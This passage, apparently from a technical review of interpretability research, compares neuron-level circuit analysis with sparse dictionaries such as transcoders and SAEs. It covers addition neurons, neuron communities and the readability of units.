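In later layers, most of the credit for a neuron's activation goes to the first token, a special marker at the start of the text, probably because so many heads attend to it by default. Arora and colleagues leave the marker out of their profiles. This makes the profiles easier to read, but for many late neurons, the profiles describe less than half of what produced the activation.

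They have not yet studied a neuron's effects on the QK circuit, but suggest that a future version could add a profile for them. Others have used learned units to represent attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, has graphs of the Dallas question in Qwen3-1.7B made with a method from the research group OpenMOSS. The graphs combine transcoder features with sparse units trained to stand in for the attention layers, so they cover more of the computation, but no longer in terms of the model's own heads and neurons.

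## Small groups of neurons that do the same job on many prompts

A circuit traced from one prompt may contain neurons that matter only for that wording, in which case researchers would have to start again for every new prompt. If the same neurons turn up wherever the model needs a certain operation, researchers could study them once and recognize them afterwards. The clearest known case of reuse is in arithmetic.

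### The addition neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Although it represents the months in a ring in the residual stream, it doesn't find the answer by moving six places around that ring. It handles weekdays and the 24-hour clock the same way, with neurons that it also uses for plain sums such as "6+8=".

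To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues learned which directions in the stream carry each quantity. For example, they ran the model on "six months after October" and "two months after April", then copied the last token's components along eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional stream from the first prompt into the second. If those directions carry the starting month and nothing else relevant, the model should now answer "December", as if the second prompt were "two months after October". They trained the directions, leaving the model unchanged, so that such swaps produced the predicted answer as often as possible.

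Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting value or the number to be added worked more than 95% of the time on the calendar and clock questions. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer almost always worked. This MLP must therefore combine the two inputs.

At that point the answer is still a number. When the researchers copied the answer directions from a question about months into an unrelated sum, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time. It never output a month. Copying from questions the model gets wrong still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had correctly added to get 30 but then failed to turn 30 into a month.

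Next, they looked for neurons that write to the answer directions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $R$, they scored each neuron's output vector by the share of its length that lies along them:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} W_{\text{down}}^{(i)}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{down}}^{(i)}\rVert}.$$

A random vector would score about 0.06 with the 16 directions for addition. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a cutoff the researchers chose by eye. The same cutoff gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The researchers had learned the directions for each task separately, so the overlap is good evidence that the model reuses the neurons.

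Zero-ablating them confirmed that they matter:

| Task | Accuracy of the whole model | 28 neurons ablated | Rest of the layer's neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |

The neurons also mattered for reworded questions. With one rewording of the weekday questions, ablating the neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%. That is still far above the 14% expected from guessing, so the rest of the model must be able to answer some of these questions without them.

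### How 28 neurons add two numbers

The model represents a number by its position on several circles. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ is at an angle of $360n/T$ degrees. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers and are unrelated to the 12 months of the year or the seven days of the week. The number 14 is at 144 degrees on the circle with period 10, in the same place as 4 and 24, and at 50.4 degrees on the circle with period 100.

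On each circle, the model computes only the remainder of the sum when divided by the circle's period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as an example. On the period-5 circle, the remainders 1 and 3 add up to 4. On the period-10 circle, 6 and 8 add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. The model does these smaller sums in parallel, and together they identify 14.

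Each of the 28 neurons has one period. Its activation rises and falls with that period as the sum increases, and its output vector points into the circle with the same period. For example, one period-10 neuron responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. The neurons in a group determine the remainder together. Each adds its output vector, scaled by its activation, and the total points to roughly the right place on the circle. Groups with different periods write in perpendicular directions, so they barely interfere with one another.

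The gates seem to help with this. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use one input vector mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the number of hours to add. In one period-5 neuron, the gate responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the up vector responds when the number to add leaves a remainder of 1. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the neurons use the multiplication between the two inputs. Adding angles requires products, as in $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$.

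The period-100 circle alone could in principle distinguish all the numbers up to 100. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, while they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) conjectures that models use circles as a kind of error-correcting code, because arranging numbers along a line would require extreme precision. The two period-2 neurons, one for odd sums and one for even, fit this idea, since ablating both shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

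This explanation is incomplete. The researchers could change the model's answer by moving its position on the circles only when they also enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, and even then the method failed on some prompts. Keeping only the 28 neurons causes errors mostly on large sums, so the cutoff probably missed some neurons with long periods. The researchers also did not study how later layers turn 14 into February, or whether other models add with similar neurons.

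### The "bag of heuristics"

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), described something much less orderly. It tested Llama3-8B and three other models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle or late layer were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers compared these neurons with a list of simple rules, and 91% matched at least one. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and promotes numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even.

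For "226 − 68 =", many such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other prompts fell less. They concluded that models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a proper algorithm or memorizing every answer.

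Most of Feucht and colleagues' neurons would individually count as heuristics too. For example, a neuron that is active when the sum is even follows a simple rule. But Feucht and colleagues also found how the rules in one layer fit together, and neurons that jointly compute a remainder look more like parts of an algorithm than separate heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues had already accepted that models use periodic features, but considered them only part of the mechanism. Their study covers 16 layers and four operations, whereas the 28 neurons are from one layer and one operation. Both studies could be right if layer 18 computes the remainders and neurons in other layers narrow down the range, though neither tests this.

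Some neurons also seem to serve more than one operation. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, and the rest were also important for at least one other.

### When the task is too broad

Models may reuse neurons unusually often for addition, because every sum requires the same operation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for reuse in five models across six tasks, from addition to multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons kept for one example were also kept for at least half of the examples.

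This is less bad than it sounds, because 10% of the neurons in these models is at least 23,000, while about 200 were enough for Arora and colleagues' verb-agreement circuits. Most of the 23,000 probably contribute little, and chance may largely determine which of those are selected. Even 4% of 23,000 is more than 900 neurons, and on most tasks ablating the recurring neurons did far more damage than ablating random ones. Ablating a task's recurring neurons also hurt that task much more than ablating another task's neurons did. But reuse was also low when Li and Subramani kept fewer neurons, and integrated gradients and RelP, the two scoring methods described earlier for tracing single prompts, mostly chose different neurons for the same task.

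Whole attention heads and MLP layers recurred far more often, in 78% to 89% of cases at the same cutoffs, but this was because much the same ones came up for every task. Ablating one task's set therefore did about as much harm as ablating another's.

One explanation is that a single task, as people define it, may involve many different computations. A model probably doesn't use all the same neurons to answer questions about volcanoes and photosynthesis. Computations can vary within narrower tasks too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines sentences in which one person gives something to another, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The signals passing between the model's parts grouped first by sentence template and then by language. The same parts may therefore carry different information on different prompts.

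### Searching ten million prompts

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter on the same prompts, without choosing any tasks, and then investigated what those neurons do. Their prompts were 10 million pieces of text, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical pages.

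For each prompt $x$, they took the model's most likely next token $\hat y$ and scored every neuron at the last position by

$$\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial h}\right| ,$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation. The score is high if the neuron is strongly active and the prediction is sensitive to it. As a check, they ranked the neurons in layer 18 by their average scores on Feucht and colleagues' prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons for plain sums and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons for questions about weekdays.

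For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together. Raw counts would favour neurons that appear on many prompts, so the researchers linked two neurons only if the pair appeared together at least five times and at least eight standard deviations more often than expected by chance. Two neurons that each appear on 100,000 of the 10 million prompts would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, so 1,100 times would be only about three standard deviations above expectation. Two neurons that each appear on 1,000 prompts would appear together 0.1 times by chance, so 20 times would be about 60 standard deviations above expectation.

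A standard algorithm called Leiden then divided this network into groups of neurons with unusually strong links to each other. No single setting for how finely to divide the network suited every behaviour, so the researchers ran the algorithm at six settings and pooled the results. They discarded groups of more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 neurons they called "always on", which made the list on over 20% of prompts.

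Appearing together doesn't show that neurons work together. To test that, Shilov and colleagues ablated neurons at the last position of new prompts and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original $p$ to the altered $q$, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

If the model was certain of a token and an ablation halves that token's probability, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. For a given prompt, a group had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

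| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The third test is needed because some layers contribute almost nothing to a given prediction. Ablating nearly everything in such layers has little effect, so any group of neurons in them would seem sufficient. The test also excludes a group that only cancels out other neurons in the same layers, because ablating that group would do damage but ablating all the neurons in those layers would not.

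### The neurons for words after "an"

One group makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with "an". Shilov and colleagues studied six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. The model normally predicts "essential" after "Diagnostic services play an", but it predicts "crucial" when the six neurons are ablated.

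They then took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The model could still complete some prompts without the group, mostly set phrases such as "to give you an example". Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. When they kept only the group and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, the median divergence was just 0.053.

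Ablating everything in those layers except the always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, so it did less damage than ablating the six alone. Some of the other neurons apparently push towards words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

To see how the six neurons contribute, the researchers tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts, keeping the other neurons in the six layers ablated except for the always-on ones. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six and 0.06 with all of them. The layer 14 neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, and adding the layer 5 neuron reduced it to 0.07. Removing any single neuron from the full six, including the one in layer 14, made almost no difference. Removing the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons together raised the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the layer 12 neuron raised it to 2.20.

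Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Anyone who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. Redundancy therefore makes behaviours harder to trace by ablation, though the neurons themselves may be no harder to read.

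Other groups are much less redundant. One group of seven neurons helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The group may work with attention heads that copy text, but Shilov and colleagues have not tested this.

### How much the groups cover

Of nearly 9 million held-out prompts, 10.3% had at least one layer in which some group passed all three tests. A single group passed in four or more layers on 8.7% of prompts, and in twelve or more on 3.3%. Groups with at most 16 neurons covered about 6.7% of prompts.

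Some groups would pass by luck, because there are thousands of them and each can pass in many different sets of layers. To estimate how often, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the groups' sizes and layers the same. In a smaller run, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Luck explains a substantial part of the headline figure, but far from all of it. Some shuffled groups may also have passed because they happened to contain one critical neuron, like the one for copying.

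A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by what they appear to do:

| Behaviour | Share of groups | Share of the prompts they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% | Completing "each other" |
| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% | Making "fraction" less likely |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% | Closing a parenthesis |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% | Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" |
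| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% | Finishing a name split into several tokens |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% | Promoting words about football |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% | Multiplying two numbers |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% | No single clear role |

The labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but the general pattern is plausible. Most groups deal with small, frequent choices about wording, and few do anything that could be called reasoning. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model benefits from reserving neurons for operations it needs often and must get exactly right. This method also finds frequent behaviours most easily.

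Even on the 10.3% of prompts, the explanation is partial, because the tests leave every attention head, all the other MLP layers and the always-on neurons intact. When the "an" group passes, the rest of the model still determines that the sentence needs a word like "essential", and the group only makes sure that the word fits the article.

The share of the model that works this way could be higher than 10.3%. The search depends heavily on which texts it covers, and a behaviour that is rare in them may leave too few links to form a group. Keeping only five neurons per layer is also restrictive, given that Feucht and colleagues found 28 for addition in one layer. The addition group that Shilov and colleagues present has only eight, in layers 18 and 19. At each setting, the algorithm puts a neuron in just one group, even if it belongs in several, and it counts a neuron's two poles as one unit.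 The method also analyses only the last token, so in "2+5=" it misses any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions.

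## What sparse dictionaries find that neurons miss, and the reverse

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many learned features are near copies of single neurons. A transcoder starts training from random directions, and its training objective doesn't refer to the neurons of the layer it imitates, so its features need not resemble them. In the later layers of most of these models, the copies account for a third to a half or more of all feature activity, so researchers could have read much of the same information from the neurons. It is less clear what the remaining features describe.

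### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder feature reads one direction, its encoder, and writes another, its decoder. A neuron pole also has an effective encoder, and its decoder is its output vector with the pole's sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above 0.6 (0.7 in their stricter counts) with those of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, these features form a tight cluster, clearly separate from the rest. Chance can't explain the cluster, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a neuron feature can still match its neuron loosely, since at a cosine of 0.7, about half of a vector's squared length is orthogonal to the neuron's.

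The table covers four Gemma 3 transcoders, each with 262,144 features per layer. An activation here means one feature firing on one token.

| Model | Neuron poles per layer | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations | Share of activations, average over second half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13,824 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20,480 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
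| Gemma 3 12B | 30,720 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43,008 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The third and fourth columns describe a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, with a cutoff of 0.6. In the last column, which uses a stricter cutoff of 0.7, the share is about half and no longer rises steadily with model size. In the first half of the layers, it is only 12% to 27%.

Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary because, on average, they fire more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size because larger models have more neurons per layer, while the dictionary stays the same size. In the 27B model there are about 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 poles, so many poles have more than one copy.

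The pattern is similar in most of the other models, though Qwen 3 1.7B has more neuron-feature activity in its first half (26%) than in its second (14%). Neuron features are also common in circuits. In graphs that trace single predictions, they made up at least 40% of the units in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, where they made up about 38%.

The copies also fire on much the same tokens as their neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with the AUC, the chance that a neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on a random one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among features whose decoders matched a neuron's, the median AUC was about 0.998 if the encoder matched closely too, but only 0.61 if the encoder's cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5. A feature can therefore write what a neuron writes and still respond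 to different text. Neuron features fire only about a third as often as their neurons, and the activations they miss are mostly the weaker ones.

### How the other features relate to the model

If a feature describes something real in a layer, a second training run should find it again. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in their random initialization, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as stable if the other run contained a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

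The dictionary with 32,000 features had 9,800 stable ones, of which 7,600 were neuron features. The dictionary with a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones. That is close to the layer's 20,480 poles, but partly by coincidence, since only about 10,500 of the 22,000 were neuron features. The stable features produced just 13.7% of the larger dictionary's activations, so a graph built from it would mostly show features that another run would not reproduce.

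These were TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. The result was very different for JumpReLU transcoders, which keep every feature whose activation exceeds a learned threshold. With 262,144 features, about 67,000 were stable, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore did not copy a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for what they represent. This is a serious exception to the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer, especially because most of the public transcoders it studies use JumpReLU.

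In a TopK transcoder, the same division appears in how far features moved during training. The encoders of neuron features ended up nearly perpendicular to their random starting directions, while the other features' encoders had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that fired at all had moved a long way, whether or not they copied a neuron.

The directions a transcoder learns depend largely on where its encoders start. When the encoders started at neuron directions, the share of features whose encoders had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder still reconstructed the layer nearly as well, which means good reconstruction does not determine which directions a dictionary learns.

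A missing copy doesn't show that a neuron is unimportant, either. In another experiment, the researchers trained a new MLP of the same design and width to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The new MLP could have copied the original perfectly, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match at a cutoff of 0.7.

The third test concerns slopes. If one changes an input to a layer slightly, each output changes by some amount, and the table of all these rates of change is the layer's Jacobian, $J_{ab}=\partial y_a/\partial x_b$. For Gemma 3 4B it has about 6.6 million entries, which differ from token to token. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of one simple matrix for each active feature, its decoder $d_f$ multiplied by its encoder $e_f$:

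$$J_{\text{transcoder}}=\sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^{\top}.$$

Slopes matter because two functions can agree at a point and behave differently around it. At $x=2$, both $x^2$ and the constant 4 equal 4, but their slopes there are 4 and 0. A transcoder could reproduce a layer's output on a prompt and still wrongly predict how that output changes when someone changes an earlier part of the model. The connections in a circuit graph depend on those predictions.

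In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the entry-by-entry cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while the other features gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping an equal number of each layer's strongest neurons, without any training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

This test favours neurons somewhat, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of the neurons' contributions, so a feature that copies an active neuron automatically earns credit. But features that combined several neurons in the right proportions would earn credit too, and as a group the other features earned very little. The test covered only JumpReLU transcoders, so the stable features found in transcoders of that kind may describe something other than how the layer responds to small changes.

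### The addition neurons again

A more direct test is possible in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, because Feucht and colleagues had already identified 28 addition neurons there. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same criterion to a transcoder with 131,072 features for that layer and found 87 features that write mainly to the directions that carry the sum. Of these, 63 were close matches for neurons, with similar activation patterns across sums of different numbers. The other 24 matched less well, and only ten of them fired on addition prompts at all.

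The researchers then subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's real output:

| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | No noticeable change |

The features together do roughly the same job as the neurons. The main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to neuron features, but the appendix shows that it requires removing all 87 features. The researchers consider 24 of these to be artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 did more damage than removing only the other 63, which shouldn't happen if the 24 had no effect. The two groups may each cover part of what the neurons write, so that when one is removed, the other can make up for much of the loss.

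In a second example, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had features that fired at particular distances from the start of a line, which a model can use to predict line breaks. Of the eight clearest features in layer 20, seven peaked at the same positions as a single neuron with a matching encoder.

### Reconstruction and behaviour

One can judge a stand-in for an MLP layer by how closely it reproduces the layer's output, or by how well the model predicts text when the stand-in takes the layer's place. For the first, researchers often use the fraction of variance unexplained,

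$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2},$$

where $y$ is the real output, $\hat y$ the approximation and $\bar y$ the average output. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and always outputting the average gives 1. For the second they use the KL divergence between the original and the altered predictions.

To compare neurons with transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron poles on each token. At first the neurons did worse on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, probably because the model normalizes the MLP's output, and this normalization no longer suited the output once the weaker poles were removed.

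The researchers then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output. The map can rescale and mix the neurons' contributions, but it adds no new units. With it, the neurons altered the model's predictions less than the transcoders did in every model family tested, but their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) remained considerably higher.

The two measures can disagree because later layers do not use every part of an output equally. Suppose an MLP outputs $(10, 1)$ and later layers respond only to the second number. Training on squared error would favour the approximation $(10, 0)$, which has an error of 1, over $(6, 1)$, which has an error of 16, even though only $(6, 1)$ leaves the later layers' response unchanged.

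Initializing a transcoder at neuron directions raised its FVU slightly, from 0.195 to 0.209, but lowered its KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16. Adding further trained terms to the neurons reduced their FVU without improving the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. That may be true on average, but a feature that matters on one prompt in a million would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

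The comparison also gives neurons an advantage, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence and the transcoders got no similar correction. A corrected transcoder might have done better too. The neurons' better result also depended on some training, though far less than a dictionary needs. In Gemma 3 4B, the map has about 6.6 million parameters per layer, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has 1.3 billion.

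Some dictionaries do better than neurons on another measure, the replacement score, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced along with Anthropic's method for making circuit graphs. The dictionary's errors appear in these graphs as error nodes, which have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. A graph that includes every neuron scores 1 but is far too large to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that with 10 to 100 units per token, roughly what people can work with, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

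Neuron graphs can be useful even when they score lower. Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses distress after a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron graph to select 41 neurons related to apology and distress, then reversed and strengthened those neurons' outputs. The share of conversations with a high distress rating fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks did not change.

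### Finding a given concept

Sparse probing tests whether a model represents a given property, such as whether a text is in French, by looking for a few units from which a simple classifier can predict that property. A larger dictionary should have an advantage here because it has more units to choose from.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 such classification tasks and found that they did no better than ordinary logistic regression. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same tasks to compare dictionaries with neurons. With only the best unit from each, neurons had the higher average AUC in all nine comparisons. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons scored 0.883 and a transcoder scored 0.843. Neurons did better on 79 tasks, worse on 15 and about equally on 19. With 16 units, the gap narrowed to 0.925 against 0.911. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best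 layer for each task after seeing the test scores, which would raise the results for both neurons and dictionaries.

The dictionaries tended to detect bigrams (phrases of two particular words) better than neurons did, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common ones, such as "social security". A detector had to distinguish the phrase from "security" without "social" before it and from "social" without "security" after it. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, a single transcoder feature had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for a single neuron. Eight neurons together reached 0.98 or 0.99, so the information was present but spread over several neurons.

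The researchers checked whether the text that activated each chosen unit most actually contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for the Gemma Scope features, but in none for the neurons. A neuron can evidently detect the phrase well without representing it, because the classifier only needs the neuron's activation to differ between the phrase and the alternatives. This casts doubt on the neurons' success in the other 113 tasks, since those scores don't measure whether the neurons represent the concepts being tested.

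The 75.6% is also the best result for any dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, a dictionary trained to learn features at several levels of generality reached 21.7%, and a plain TopK transcoder reached only 2.6%, although the two had similar AUCs. A dictionary can represent phrases much more cleanly than neurons do, but whether it does depends on how it was trained.

The difference makes sense because a language has many phrases, each of them rare, and a layer of Gemma 3 4B has only 20,480 neuron poles. The layer might therefore represent phrases with combinations of neurons, while a transcoder with 262,144 features can have a separate feature for each common phrase.

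### How readable the units are

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs on a standard set of tests in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested the neurons as they are, and also after keeping only the ten most active on each token. These are some of the results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, including scores for an MLP layer with random, untrained weights:

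| Test | SAE | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description predicts when the unit fires | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

The first row shows how much thresholding helps. With only the ten strongest neurons kept, the score was within 0.01 of the SAE's, and the result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B. But an untrained layer also scored 0.679, so most of the score reflects how easy the test is, and only the last tenth of a point can distinguish neurons from SAEs. Keeping only ten neurons lowered the sparse probing score, presumably because the neuron that responds to a given concept is often not among the ten. The third test involves removing, for example, a classifier's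 reliance on gender when it judges someone's profession. The SAE did best, but the researchers warn that these scores are very unstable.

One annotator rated 50 units of each kind without knowing which was which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 32 of the neurons after thresholding, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. With one annotator and 50 units of each kind, only the transcoder's result stands out. Its lead came mostly from features that respond to surface details such as a particular word.

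How readable a neuron is depends heavily on how strongly it activates. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this with a sorting test. They gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten passages that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one more passage to match to the right unit. When all the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When the passages came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse with neurons.

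Part of that gap may come from what each kind of unit leaves out, since a neuron feature excludes about two-thirds of the times its neuron is active. But some transcoder features also separate meanings that a neuron combines. For example, one feature for the colour red is built from several neurons with broader roles.

A feature can be readable even if the model doesn't use it. In Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues found that 66% of a transcoder's features had decoders unlike any neuron's (cosine below 0.3). They judged 28% of a sample of these to represent a concept, compared with 32% for features that closely matched a neuron. The transcoder may have split the neurons' roles into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't use. Ye and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their analysis. The Jacobian results make the second explanation more plausible for some transcoders.

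### Splitting, absorption and cost

Training a dictionary to be sparse can also distort the concepts it learns. Suppose an SAE has one feature for US cities and another for New York, with perpendicular unit decoders $d_1$ and $d_2$. If both fire with strength 1 on "New York", the output is $d_1+d_2$ and the sparsity penalty is 2. The SAE could instead give the New York feature a decoder of $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and let it fire alone with strength 1.41. The output is identical and the penalty falls to 1.41, so training favours this arrangement, even though the US cities feature no longer fires on New York.

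Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one concept is a special case of the other, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while leaving the reconstruction perfect. The cases where the feature wrongly fails to activate are hard to spot, because the passages that do activate it still all mention US cities.

Neurons are under no such penalty, and in the tests above they showed almost no absorption. But the untrained layer scored nearly as low, so a low score could also mean that a layer has no clear general feature. Dictionaries don't always show absorption either. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw it in the transcoders they trained only when they altered the training.

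In a related problem called splitting, a dictionary divides one concept among many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger dictionaries had even more specialized features. Researchers who want a "say 'during'" unit therefore have to assemble it by hand.

Reconstruction errors are a larger obstacle. The biggest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku had 30 million features and still left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained. In one request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the units on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse. Neuron circuits have no error term, but an SAE circuit could include this unreadable term as one of its units, even in Arora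 and colleagues' verb-agreement tests, where the two kinds of circuit matched in size.

Training a sparse dictionary also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9B model takes about 3,844 hours. Someone who wants to follow how a model changes during training would have to repeat much of this work for each version.

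### The case for dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues give the strongest argument that the extra effort is worthwhile. One cross-layer feature can replace a long chain of units that each pass on the same information. For a question about Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path in which every step was about Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph needed only features from the first layer. In one pair of example graphs, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 without. Graphs like these helped the researchers find and test mechanisms for planning, hallucination and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

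They also compared dictionaries directly with neurons in an 18-layer model, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on every measure. This seems to contradict the more recent results, but the researchers treated the neurons differently. They set every activation below a fixed threshold to zero and describe no correction for what this removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result without a correction, but when they added one, neurons did better on KL divergence.

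A fixed cutoff may also have hurt the neurons' results. In Qwen 3, typical activations grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a cutoff that suits the middle layers would remove too many neurons from the early layers and too few from the late ones. Keeping a set number of neurons in each layer avoids this, though nobody has shown how much the fixed cutoff mattered in Anthropic's model.

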